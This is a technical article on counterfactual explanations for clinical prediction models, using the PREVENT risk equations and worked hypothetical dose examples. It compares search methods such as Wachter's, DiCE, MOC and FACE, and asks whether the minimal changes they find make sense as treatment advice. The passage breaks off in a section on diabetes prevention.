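# Counterfactual explanations for clinical prediction models: proximity, and whether clinicians accept minimal changes to treatment

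## Clinical prediction models and the idea of a counterfactual explanation

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained computer program that uses a patient's recorded data, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to predict a diagnosis, the chance of a future event such as a stroke, or the treatment that suits the patient. Some are short equations that doctors can work out by hand. Others are machine learning models with thousands or millions of fitted numbers, so nobody can follow by eye how a patient's data led to the output.

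A counterfactual explanation helps people understand a single prediction by showing an altered version of the patient's data for which the same model gives a different prediction, specified in advance. For example, with a systolic blood pressure of 127 instead of 138, a man would have fallen into the lower-risk group. Many altered versions would change a given prediction, and most methods look for the one closest to the patient's actual data, called the original case. This preference is the proximity principle. In medicine, people often read the result as advice to change the patient's treatment a little. We cannot tell from the mathematics of closeness whether clinicians would accept such advice or make small treatment changes themselves.

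### What goes in and what comes out

The American Heart Association developed the PREVENT equations in 2023, using data from over 6.5 million US adults. They estimate a person's chance of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure within ten years and, for people under 60, within thirty. The inputs are age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a blood pressure reading), kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and whether the person takes blood-pressure drugs or statins.

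MDCalc, an online collection of medical calculators, publishes the equations in full, so anyone can calculate a patient's risk. One example is a 62-year-old man who does not smoke, has no diabetes and takes neither kind of drug. His systolic pressure is 138, his total cholesterol 5.2 mmol/L, his HDL cholesterol 1.3 and his kidney filtration rate 90. The equation multiplies his values by fixed weights and adds the products. The sum, x, is −2.37, which is the logarithm of his odds, and the formula eˣ/(1 + eˣ) converts it to a ten-year risk of 8.5%.

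Using that percentage to choose a treatment requires a decision threshold, the value at which a prediction leads to a different action. For stage 1 hypertension (a systolic pressure of 130 to 139, or a diastolic pressure of 80 to 89), the 2025 US blood-pressure guideline sets the threshold at a ten-year risk of 7.5%. Doctors start drugs if the risk is at or above 7.5%, and otherwise first try three to six months of lifestyle changes. The man at 8.5% therefore gets a prescription.

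Committees set different risk thresholds for different treatments. For cholesterol, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton) gives thresholds of 5% for starting a statin and 10% for a high-intensity one, based on a related equation that leaves out heart failure. The usual reasoning, according to *Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024), is that the benefit of treatment grows with a patient's risk while the harms and costs stay fixed or grow more slowly. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which the model's answer switches. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, with average risk factors, men cross the 7.5% threshold at age 63 and women at 68.

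Other models predict a treatment. Qin, Chignell and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)*, trained one on the 17 symptom scores of the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression. It predicts one of two classes of antidepressant, either an SSRI, which acts mainly on serotonin, or an SNRI, which acts on serotonin and norepinephrine. The threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 (SSRI) to 1 (SNRI), and it marks only which class the output is closer to. No committee chose this threshold, and it does not reflect a weighing of harms.

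### Attribution and counterfactual for the same patient

The more familiar way to explain a prediction is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed. To score the 62-year-old's inputs we need someone to compare him with. Let that be a man of 55 with a systolic pressure of 130 and a total cholesterol of 4.8, but otherwise the same, whose predicted risk is 4.6%. Age accounts for 78% of the gap between the two men, measured in log-odds, blood pressure for 18%, and cholesterol for the small remainder. (Where the equation combines two inputs in one term, this calculation splits the term equally between them, as the popular attribution method SHAP would.)

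The counterfactual explanation for the same man is that a systolic pressure of 127 would have given him a risk of 7.46%, just under the threshold, while 128 would not have been low enough.

So attribution ranks age first by a wide margin, while the counterfactual leaves age unchanged. Both are correct, because attribution explains how the figure came to be 8.5% and the counterfactual measures how far the man is from the threshold in one particular direction. In a toy example in *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), a paper on explanations for healthcare, changing two inputs likewise turns a patient's prediction from survival to death, while the input that contributed most to the survival prediction keeps its value. Counterfactual explanations show how to reach a different decision, but as Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) note in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers,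 they do not explicitly answer why the original decision was made.

### Treatment as input, treatment as output

What that route means in medicine depends on where the treatment sits in the model, and the literature often mixes the two cases.

When treatment is a model input, as blood-pressure drugs and statins are in PREVENT, an altered version of the patient can include another therapy or dose. *Counterfactual explanation of machine learning survival models* (2020) gives the example of a treatment that failed because the dose was small (one tablet). Anyone who hears that will conclude that more tablets would have worked. The phrase "treatment plan" in the title of *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025), a paper on computing such explanations, also suggests that the changed treatment would work.

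When a model predicts treatment, a counterfactual explanation describes how the patient would have to differ for the prediction to change. Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals*, studied the decision to give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They based their approach on how doctors discuss cases, as in "I would have given the drug if the pressure had been lower and falling." This tells a colleague what would have changed the speaker's decision and does not suggest lowering the patient's pressure. Three physicians later judged how well the computed counterfactuals explained decisions in this way.

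The model in the depression study also has treatment as its output, though Qin and colleagues do not always treat it as such. They took a patient for whom the model predicted an SSRI and looked for the nearest set of symptom scores that would change the prediction to an SNRI. They held the score for psychic anxiety fixed, reasoning that anxiety does not change quickly. The resulting counterfactual added two points each for loss of appetite and trouble falling asleep. Both items are scored from 0 to 2 on the standard scale, so this "minimal" change takes the patient from no trouble to the top score on both.

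This counterfactual is usable as a description of the model, but following it as advice would mean making the patient worse to change the prescription. Yet Qin and colleagues write of feasible options for adjusting the scores to switch between the two drug classes, and holding the anxiety score fixed only makes sense if someone intends to alter the others.

They also read the result as causal, as evidence of how symptoms influence what clinicians prescribe. That is hard to accept because the data come from 1,468 participants in ten randomised trials, where chance assigned the drug and no clinician chose it on the basis of symptoms such as appetite. The two classes also do not quite match their names. The team sorted patients partly by dose, so someone on 60 mg of duloxetine, an SNRI, counts as an SSRI patient.

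The reported accuracy of 85% does not justify the causal interpretation. Only 347 participants were labelled SNRI, against 1,121 labelled SSRI, and the team made up the difference with artificial patients interpolated from real ones. The test results include 1,121 patients in each class, so some of them are artificial. The model may have learned differences between the trials, or patterns that the interpolation created. Either way, its counterfactual explanations describe the model, and connecting them to prescribing would require other data.

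### Causal counterfactuals

In medical statistics, "counterfactual" also has an older meaning, which is what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. A model can be wrong about this causal counterfactual even if its counterfactual explanations are flawless. *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (2022) presents a method for estimating such outcomes, including the blood pressure of intensive-care patients with and without vasopressors. Nobody can check these estimates directly against real records, because each patient received only one course of treatment. In PREVENT, changing the 62-year-old's entry for blood-pressure drugs from no to yes raises his predicted risk from 8.5% to 10.9%. If his pressure is also lowered to 127, as the drugs might do, the predicted risk is still 9.8%. This doesn't mean the drugs harm him. People who take them mostly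 had high blood pressure to begin with, and the equation reflects that history. The American Heart Association therefore warns that the equations "are not intended to calculate change in risk" when treatment alters the inputs. Lin and colleagues believe that editing the inputs is nevertheless widespread in practice. In their New Zealand data, changing "smoker" to "ex-smoker" lowered smokers' median five-year risk from 3.9% to 2.5%, while a causal method gave 2.8%.

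### From possible worlds to data protection law

The preference for the closest alternative comes from philosophy. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) applied the idea to automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Scholars were debating whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them. Wachter and colleagues argued that it contains no legally binding right of that kind, and that an explanation can be useful without revealing how the model works. In their standard example, a person refused a loan is told that their income was £30,000 and that they would have got the loan with £45,000. Such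 a statement, they argued, helps a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

They also trained a small neural network to predict diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage from eight inputs, and computed what would have to differ for each woman to score 0.5. For one woman, the result was a serum insulin level of 154.3 two hours into the test. The computation trades off closeness to the desired score against closeness to the original case.

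Wachter and colleagues put less weight on finding the single closest counterfactual than much of the later literature does. They thought several different explanations would often help a person more, and they noted that philosophers had never agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds. They deliberately left out causal models, but conceded that medical professionals choosing an intervention might need them.

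The law has since moved toward counterfactual explanations. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on one of its judgments, it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. The judgment concerned the credit scoring of a customer who was refused a phone contract of €10 a month, and it does not require anyone to report the smallest such change.

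### Five properties

Researchers usually judge counterfactual explanations by five properties. Validity means that the altered input gets the desired prediction. Proximity is how close the altered input is to the original case under a stated distance measure. Sparsity is how few features change. Plausibility is whether the altered input looks like a patient who could exist, judged by experts or by comparison with the data. Actionability is whether someone can change the altered features.

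Papers score counterfactual explanations differently. In *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a high sparsity score means that most features stayed unchanged. In *CEL* (2026), a software library for comparing methods, the score is the share of features that changed, so lower is better. Measures of plausibility vary more. *CEL* uses a statistical estimate of how likely the altered input is, and Nagesh and colleagues also asked physicians. For actionability, *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) relies on users to name the features they are willing to change.

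Four one-feature changes to the 62-year-old show how the properties come apart. All four are equally sparse.

| Change to the original case | Predicted risk | Valid (under 7.5%)? | Plausible? | Actionable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure 138 → 127 | 7.46% | yes | yes | yes, through diet or exercise |
| Age 62 → 60 | 7.49% | yes | yes | no |
| Total cholesterol 5.2 → 1.4 mmol/L | 7.48% | yes | no | no |
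| Blood-pressure drugs no → yes | 10.9% | no | yes | yes |

The cholesterol figure lies far below 3.4 mmol/L, the bottom of the range that Krishnan and colleagues examined. Comparing two years of age with 11 points of systolic pressure requires a common scale, and the spread of each feature among patients is an obvious choice. In the New Zealand cohort, the standard deviation is 9.8 years for age and 15 points for systolic pressure. Two years is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation and 11 points nearly three quarters, so by this measure the closest valid version of the man is the one aged 60. But a person cannot change their age, so Verma and colleagues restrict the search to features that a person can act on, and use distance only to rank the remaining options.

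## How algorithms find the nearest input that reverses a prediction

We could do the calculations for the 62-year-old man on a pocket calculator because the PREVENT equation is short and we changed one input at a time. When a model has thirty inputs that can all change together, we need a computer search, with a formula that defines "close". Most methods build on the formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

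### A penalty for missing the target, plus a distance

The formula gives each candidate input a total, and the search looks for the candidate with the lowest one:

total = λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the candidate, f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate, and y′ is the output we want. The squared term is a penalty that grows as f(x′) moves away from y′. The other term, d, is the distance between the candidate and the original case. The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the distance.

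To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues take the difference in each feature, divide it by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) describes how much patients typically differ on a feature. Suppose five patients take 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 mg of a drug. The median dose is 10 mg, and the five doses differ from it by 10, 5, 0, 10 and 30 mg. The median of those differences, 10 mg, is the MAD. If a clerk types 400 instead of 40, the MAD stays at 10 mg, while the standard deviation rises from about 15 mg to more than 150 mg. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD partly because it is robust to extreme values.

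The search works like training a neural network, except that it adjusts the input instead of the model's weights. It starts from random values for x′, works out which small change in each feature would lower the total, makes those changes, and repeats. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and thought the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Because the search can get stuck at a point where every small step raises the total even though a better point exists elsewhere, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other end points can serve as additional explanations.

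When λ is small, the patient's unchanged data often has the lowest total, because its distance of zero makes up for the penalty. The procedure therefore finds the best candidate for one value of λ, raises λ, searches again, and stops when the output is close enough to the target. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) prints Wachter's formula with λ in front of the distance instead of the penalty, so raising λ there would pull the answer back towards the patient.

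### A worked example

A hypothetical patient takes 20 mg of drug A and 4 mg of drug B and eats 10 g of salt a day. A simple model gives him a score of 0.6 and predicts uncontrolled blood pressure for any score above 0. Changing any one of the three features could bring the score down to 0.

| Feature | Effect on the score | MAD | Change needed on its own | The same change in MADs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
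| Drug A | −0.04 per extra mg | 10 mg | +15 mg | 1.5 |
| Drug B | −0.10 per extra mg | 2 mg | +6 mg | 3 |
| Daily salt | −0.15 per gram less | 2 g | −4 g | 2 |

With Wachter's distance, the nearest counterfactual explanation is 15 mg more of drug A and nothing else. One MAD of drug A lowers the score by 0.4, one MAD of salt by 0.3 and one MAD of drug B by 0.2, so replacing any of the extra drug A with another change adds distance. For this reason, sums of absolute differences tend to give sparse answers.

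Raising λ moves the answer towards 15 mg. At λ = 2 nothing changes. At λ = 5 the best candidate adds 8.75 mg and scores 0.25, at λ = 25 it adds 13.75 mg and scores 0.05, and at λ = 100 it adds 14.7 mg and scores about 0.01. Once the dose changes, the remaining score is 1.25/λ, so the search never reaches 15 mg, and a patient who followed its answer would still be on the wrong side of the threshold. This may be one reason why, in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), Wachter's method gave an answer that reversed the model's prediction in only 89 to 92% of cases, while a later method, DiCE, did so in nearly 100%.

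One remedy is to aim slightly past the threshold. Another is to require the input to reach the threshold and minimise the distance among only those inputs that do, as in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023). A third is a penalty that drops to zero once the output is good enough. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical case, the method behind the one-tablet example in the previous section. The method predicts the mean time until an event such as a relapse, and its penalty is max(0, r − gain), where the gain is the extra time that the altered input would bring. The modeller has to choose r, the smallest gain that separates one group of patients from another.

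If we instead square each difference (in MADs) before adding, the nearest valid input for the same patient has 8.3 mg more of drug A, 0.8 mg more of drug B and 1.2 g less salt. This changes three treatments at once, while using the absolute distance changes only one. With squaring, the first small step in any feature adds almost nothing to the distance and each further step adds more, so spreading the change across features keeps the total smaller. The size of each change in MADs is proportional to the feature's effect per MAD, which is 0.4 for drug A, 0.2 for drug B and 0.3 for salt.

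If drug A comes in 10 mg tablets, neither answer matches a dose the pharmacy can supply. Adding one tablet leaves the score at 0.2, so if only drug A may change, the doctor has to round 15 mg up to 20 mg, which takes the score to −0.2. Rounding after the search can miss a closer answer. For features with fixed steps, Wachter and colleagues set the feature to each allowed value in turn, rerun the search for the others, and keep the closest result. Here, their rule gives 10 mg more of drug A and 1.3 g less salt, at a distance of 1.67 MADs, compared with 2 MADs for the 20 mg answer.

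If drug B also comes only in 2 mg tablets, and the patient can measure salt only in whole grams, four plans tie at a distance of 2. He could take 20 mg more of drug A, take 10 mg more of drug A and add 2 mg of drug B, take 10 mg more of drug A and eat 2 g less salt, or eat 4 g less salt without changing his drugs. Proximity gives no reason to prefer any of these plans, although a doctor would be unlikely to consider them equivalent.

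### How far "minimal" depends on the scale

The 15 mg answer also depends on drug A's MAD being 10 mg. If that MAD were 5 mg, 15 mg would count as 3 units, and the nearest counterfactual explanation would be 4 g less salt, at 2 units. The switch happens at a MAD of 7.5 mg. The patient and the model stay the same, and only the doses that other patients take change. A hospital could therefore turn a recommendation about a drug into one about diet by taking its MADs from a different clinic, without retraining the model.

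The table gives the smallest valid change for this one patient under several ways of measuring distance.

| Distance | Drug A | Drug B | Daily salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences, in MADs | +15 mg | same | same |
| The same, with a MAD of 5 mg for drug A | same | same | −4 g |
| Sum of squared differences, in MADs | +8.3 mg | +0.8 mg | −1.2 g |
| Largest single difference, in MADs | +6.7 mg | +1.3 mg | −1.3 g |
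| Absolute differences, no scaling, salt in grams | same | same | −4 g |
| Absolute differences, no scaling, salt in milligrams | same | +6 mg | same |

In the last two rows, the nearest change switches from salt to drug B because the units for salt differ. Counting changed features would not identify the nearest change either, since each of the three options changes only one feature.

Many methods divide each change by the feature's range, its highest recorded value minus its lowest. Suppose doses of drug A in the data run from 0 to 40 mg and salt intake runs from 3 to 15 g. A 4 g change in salt is then a third of its range and a 15 mg change in drug A is three eighths, so the salt change is nearer. If one more patient in the data takes 80 mg of drug A, the 15 mg change falls to less than a fifth of the range, and the drug A change is nearer again. A single unusual prescription can therefore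 change which input is nearest for other patients. Dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids this.

Dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) fails for drugs that most patients do not take. If 60% of the patients in the data do not take drug A, the median dose is 0 and more than half of the deviations from it are 0, so the MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero. A programmer has to choose another scale, and that choice determines the distance between not taking the drug and taking it.

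Wachter and colleagues showed the effect of scaling on real data. Their model predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and they looked for the closest input that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With unscaled squared distance, the closest counterfactual had an impossible grade average of −1.6. Scaling by the standard deviation gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. With absolute differences measured in MADs, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score fell, to 32.4.

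*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, adds several distances to those above and notes that the choice strongly affects the results. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. If patients on high doses of drug A also tend to be on high doses of drug B, raising both together counts as a smaller change than raising one and lowering the other. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses cosine distance, which compares only the proportions between features. Doubling every value, including every drug dose, therefore gives a distance of zero.

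A distance scale derived from data is not necessarily the right one. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the chosen distance may not match the similarity the model uses. For example, a model may treat 20 and 40 mg of a drug as nearly the same and 0 and 5 mg as very different, while the MAD puts the first pair four times as far apart as the second. Limiting distance also does not rule out absurd changes. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) gives the example of a medical counterfactual explanation that requires the patient's height to change by three metres.

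### Starting from a real patient

An algorithm can avoid impossible patients by starting from real ones. The nearest unlike neighbour is the patient in the data who is closest to the original case and for whom the model predicts the other class. Google's What-If Tool shows this patient's record, as Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) explain in *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package. The record is plausible because the patient is real, but the neighbour may be far from the original case and differ in almost every feature.

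In *NICE*, Brughmans and Martens (2021) build the counterfactual from the neighbour. They accept only a neighbour whom the model classifies correctly, so for our patient it would be someone whose blood pressure really was under control. The algorithm copies the neighbour's values into the original case one feature at a time. In each round it tries every remaining feature, keeps the best swap, and checks whether the prediction has changed. If no earlier swap changes the prediction, the last one produces the neighbour's full record, which is a valid counterfactual. The method therefore always returns an answer, and it requires only the model's predictions.

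Suppose the nearest such neighbour takes 10 mg more of drug A and 3 mg more of drug B than our patient, and eats 1 g less salt. Copying the neighbour's value for drug A alone lowers the score to 0.2, for drug B alone to 0.3, and for salt alone to 0.45. The version of NICE that aims for sparsity chooses the change that lowers the score most, so it copies drug A first. Copying drug B as well lowers the score to −0.1, and the search stops with two changes, at a distance of 2.5 MADs.

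NICE also has a version that aims for proximity and ranks swaps by the drop in score per unit of distance. It does worse with these numbers. After drug A it swaps salt, which leaves the score at 0.05, so it has to copy drug B as well and ends with the neighbour's complete record, 3 MADs away. The algorithm looks only one step ahead and can use only the neighbour's values, so it cannot find the 15 mg solution. Brughmans and Martens nevertheless report that the shortcut works very well in their experiments. Its hybrids also lose part of the original advantage, because a mixture of two real patients may not resemble any real patient.

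### Several answers instead of one

The ties and reversals above are a good reason to show more than one counterfactual explanation. Running the same search several times will often return near-copies of the same answer. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a whole set at once. Their software, DiCE, minimises

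loss = average miss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

For numerical features, the distance is Wachter's, averaged over the features instead of summed. A categorical feature, such as smoker or non-smoker, counts 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes. Diversity is the determinant of a table with one row and one column for each answer, where each entry is 1/(1 + D) and D is the distance between the row's answer and the column's answer. For two answers, the diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as the distance between them grows.

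The paper's weights are λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. If both answers for the blood pressure patient are "15 mg more of drug A", the loss is 0.25, all of it from distance. If one answer is instead 4 g less salt, the distance term rises to 0.29, but subtracting the diversity of 0.79 brings the loss down to −0.50. DiCE minimizes the loss, so it would show the doctor both options.

The penalty for missing the target also differs from Wachter's. Mothilal and colleagues argue that a squared penalty pulls the prediction towards exactly 0 or 1, when it only needs to cross the threshold. Their penalty falls to zero once the prediction is past the threshold by a fixed margin of one unit of log-odds. Because of this margin, if we read our patient's score as log-odds, the loss for a single answer is lowest at a score of −1. Reaching that score takes 40 mg more of drug A, though 15 mg more would be enough to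 cross the threshold. Unless a limit stops the search, he would then be on 60 mg, more than anyone in the data. DiCE has a step that resets features to their original values while the prediction holds, but only if they changed very little.

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* that nobody can sensibly fix the weights in advance because the goals conflict. Their method, MOC, uses no weights and treats four goals separately: the gap between the candidate's prediction and the target, the candidate's distance from the original input, the number of changed features, and the distance to the nearest real record. It returns the Pareto set, which contains every candidate for which no other is at least as good on all four goals and better on at least one.

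MOC measures distance with Gower's formula, which handles mixed data:

distance = average over features of |difference| / range for numbers, and 0 or 1 for categories

If the data record a drug only as yes or no, starting it adds 1 to the distance, as much as moving drug A from the lowest dose in the data to the highest. If they record the drug in milligrams, starting it at a small dose adds little. So the way a hospital codes its prescriptions affects whether starting a new drug can ever be the minimal change.

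MOC searches with an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of candidates, mixes their values, alters some at random, occasionally resets a feature to the patient's own value, and keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats, preferring those that differ from the rest. For one applicant in a German credit data set, it found 136 candidates, of which 82 reached the desired prediction. MOC keeps the other 54 because a candidate that falls short of the threshold can be closer to the original input than any that crosses it. In the blood pressure example, adding 10 mg of drug A would be kept for this reason. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) treats keeping such candidates as a defect and ranks the goals by priority instead.

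De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, also return a Pareto set, but they search a grid of allowed steps for each feature, which suits drugs that come in fixed tablet sizes. Ten steps for each of ten features give ten billion combinations, so the algorithm abandons a branch as soon as changing the remaining features could no longer bring the prediction over the threshold. It can calculate exactly how far those features could move the prediction for some models, but for others it estimates this from SHAP values, and the guarantee of finding every optimal answer then depends on the accuracy of the estimate. During the search, a second model rejects candidates that look unlike the data. If it did this only at the end, a close but unrealistic candidate might already have pushed out a realistic one slightly farther away.

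After almost a decade of such proposals, *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) concludes that no single method is best. It describes running several methods together and keeping the counterfactuals that none of the others beat.

### Paths through dense data

Poyiadzi and colleagues object to relying on nearness for a different reason. A counterfactual can be realistic and close to the original input, yet there may be no realistic way to reach it because no real cases lie in between. Their method, FACE, accepts a longer path if it passes through regions with many real cases.

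FACE treats each record in the data as a point and links any two that lie within a set distance of each other. Each link's weight is its length times a factor that rises as the data get sparser around the link's midpoint. In the paper's experiments, the factor is minus the logarithm of the density. The algorithm then finds the chain of links with the lowest total weight from the original case to any record that has the desired prediction with enough confidence and lies in a dense enough region. For example, one link of length 1.5 through a region with a density of 0.05 has a weight of 1.5 × 3.0 = 4.5. Three links of length 1 through a density of 0.5 have a total weight of 3 × 0.69 = 2.1, so FACE takes this route even though it is twice as long.

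Each point on a FACE path is a different person in the data, not a stage in one patient's treatment. The path shows that patients with intermediate values exist, but it gives no evidence that any one patient moved along it. A separate family of methods handles sequences of treatments. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) extends FACE with a Bayesian network, a model of how the features depend on each other.

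### Looking for the boundary directly

Searching by gradual steps fails for some of the most common models used on tabular hospital data. A random forest, for example, combines many decision trees, and its prediction is constant within boxes such as "drug A between 20 and 32.5 mg, salt above 8 g". A small step within a box doesn't change the prediction, so it doesn't show which direction to search. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) instead finds the nearest box with the other label, and the nearest point of that box is the closest counterfactual explanation. The method computes in advance which box is nearest for each part of the input space, so it can find the closest counterfactual for a new patient within milliseconds, with a guarantee that nothing closer exists.

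*Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* describes a method for any model that gives a yes-or-no prediction. The method picks pairs of correctly classified records, one from each class. It tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the prediction switches, and repeats. Ten halvings locate the decision boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two records. The method does this for many pairs and chooses the boundary point closest to the original case by straight-line (Euclidean) distance. A boundary point it did not sample may be closer, but using more pairs makes a large gap between the chosen point and the true nearest one less likely.

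The method deletes boundary points that would change the patient's sex or another category. If none are left, it holds the categories fixed, allows each numerical feature to move by up to 20% of its current value, and looks for the point in that box closest to the boundary. Our patient could then add 4 mg of drug A and 0.8 mg of drug B and cut 2 g of salt. That brings the score to 0.06, so the prediction is still "uncontrolled" even at the best point in the box. A patient who does not take a drug can never start it under this rule, because 20% of zero is zero.

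### Regions instead of single points

The closest valid input lies on the decision boundary or just beyond it, so a small deviation can make it invalid. If the explanation says to add 15 mg of drug A and the patient adds only 14, the prediction does not reverse. Maragno and colleagues look for a point that stays valid even if every feature is slightly off. They minimize the distance while requiring that x′ + s reach the threshold for every deviation s up to a chosen size ρ.

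If each feature for our patient can be off by up to a fifth of its MAD, which is 2 mg of drug A, 0.4 mg of drug B and 0.4 g of salt, the errors add 0.18 to the score in the worst case. The treatment change must then lower the score by 0.78, and the closest way to do that is 19.5 mg more of drug A. The explanation becomes an interval for each feature, with drug A raised by 17.5 to 21.5 mg, drug B within 0.4 mg of its present value and salt within 0.4 g. The 20 mg that a pharmacy can supply falls within the interval for drug A.

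The algorithm first finds the closest valid point, then the deviation that most threatens that point's validity. It adds this deviation to a list and searches again for a point that stays valid under every deviation on the list. Here the first answer is 15 mg, which the worst deviation makes invalid. The second is 19.5 mg, which no deviation makes invalid. This protection covers small departures by the patient. Maragno and colleagues show with an example that it may not hold after a small change in the model, such as retraining on new data.

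This requires a larger change, 4.5 mg more in this case, and someone also has to choose ρ. However, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* found that regions with a guaranteed prediction generally change no more features than single points do. It also found that, for one type of tree model, 23% of the single points that DiCE returned included at least one change that the new prediction did not depend on. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, call such a region an interval counterfactual explanation, and note that almost all methods still return single points.

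### Keeping age fixed and doses in range

By distance alone, the nearest valid version of the 62-year-old man was a younger one, which is why Verma and colleagues search only among actionable inputs. They write this limit into Wachter's objective, together with two further costs:

total = λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) + g(x′ − x) + l(x′; X), with x′ restricted to a set 𝒜

Here 𝒜 is the set of actionable inputs, g penalizes each changed feature, and l penalizes distance from the training data X. If sex lies outside 𝒜, no counterfactual can change it, whereas a high penalty only makes such a change unlikely. NICE lets the user multiply the penalty for changing a feature to steer the search away from it.

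| Method | Age and sex | Doses |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | no rule to hold them fixed | stay within the range in the training data |
| DiCE | the user lists the features that may change | the user sets a lowest and highest value |
| MOC | resets chosen features to the patient's own values | moves values outside a range back to its edge |
| FACE | removes links between people of different sex, and lets age change in one direction only | follow from the records on the path |
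| *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* | deletes boundary points that break a rule such as "same age or older" | up to 20% above or below the current dose |

If an algorithm can raise a patient's age but not lower it, it can still produce useless advice such as "increase your age," which Dandl and colleagues mention as a possible output of a diabetes model. Holding age fixed is safer for treatment decisions.

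For doses, MOC allows any value between the lowest and highest in the data unless the user enters other limits. In our example, that would allow 40 mg of drug A because somebody in the data took 40 mg. That person may have had healthy kidneys, and our patient may not. The distance formula doesn't account for that difference, so a doctor has to enter a lower maximum before the search begins. With a maximum of 30 mg, the smallest change becomes 10 mg more of drug A and 1.3 g less salt.

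## The argument for small changes in medicine, and where it fails

The search returns the closest valid input because its formula favors closeness. A doctor would need other reasons to prefer that input. People offer about four, though the technical papers state only some of them.

### Reasons for keeping a change small

The most common argument for small changes is that people find them easier to understand and carry out. Wachter and colleagues chose a distance measure that favors changing few features, partly because such explanations are easier to communicate. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, find the same idea in later work, including a remark by Mothilal and colleagues that a counterfactual is intuitively more feasible if it changes fewer features. *Unifying VXAI* lists 25 papers that score counterfactual explanations on how minimal they are,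 on the grounds that small changes make them understandable and believable. In health, *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* prefers nearby counterfactuals so that a patient can, for example, avoid high blood sugar without drastic changes. *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* reports that its counterfactuals change two features on average, and infers from this that clinicians will find them easier to act on.

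Tolerability is a reason to prefer small changes that comes more from medicine than from programming. A patient who takes 20 mg of a drug without side effects will probably tolerate a little more of it, while a new drug may cause an unexpected cough or rash.

A third reason to keep changes small is that the model's predictions are more reliable for patients like those in its training data. The original case is a real patient, so a slightly altered version should still resemble those patients. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in clinical reasoning, adds that if a diagnosis changes only after an excessive or implausible modification, the explanation may not be clinically useful.

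Finally, a doctor who changes one thing at a time can trace its effect. If the patient's blood pressure falls by the next visit, the doctor knows why, and if the patient feels dizzy, the doctor knows what to stop.

These reasons don't all favour the same answer. For the blood pressure patient, minimising squared differences gave a little more of both drugs and a little less salt. Each change is small and so perhaps tolerable, but the doctor could not tell which one had worked.

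### Minimum viable recommendations for preventing diabetes

*A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* (Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues, 2022) applies the argument for small changes to type 2 diabetes. It uses the records of 5,582 Canadian primary-care patients, half of whom later developed the disease. The inputs were age, sex, whether the patient had hypertension, fasting blood sugar, body mass index (BMI), systolic blood pressure and four blood fats.

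Their classifier draws the smallest closed region around each group that contains most of that group and excludes the other. The search then scatters 10,000 points evenly through the low-risk region, holds age, sex and existing hypertension fixed, and picks the point closest to the patient in straight-line distance.

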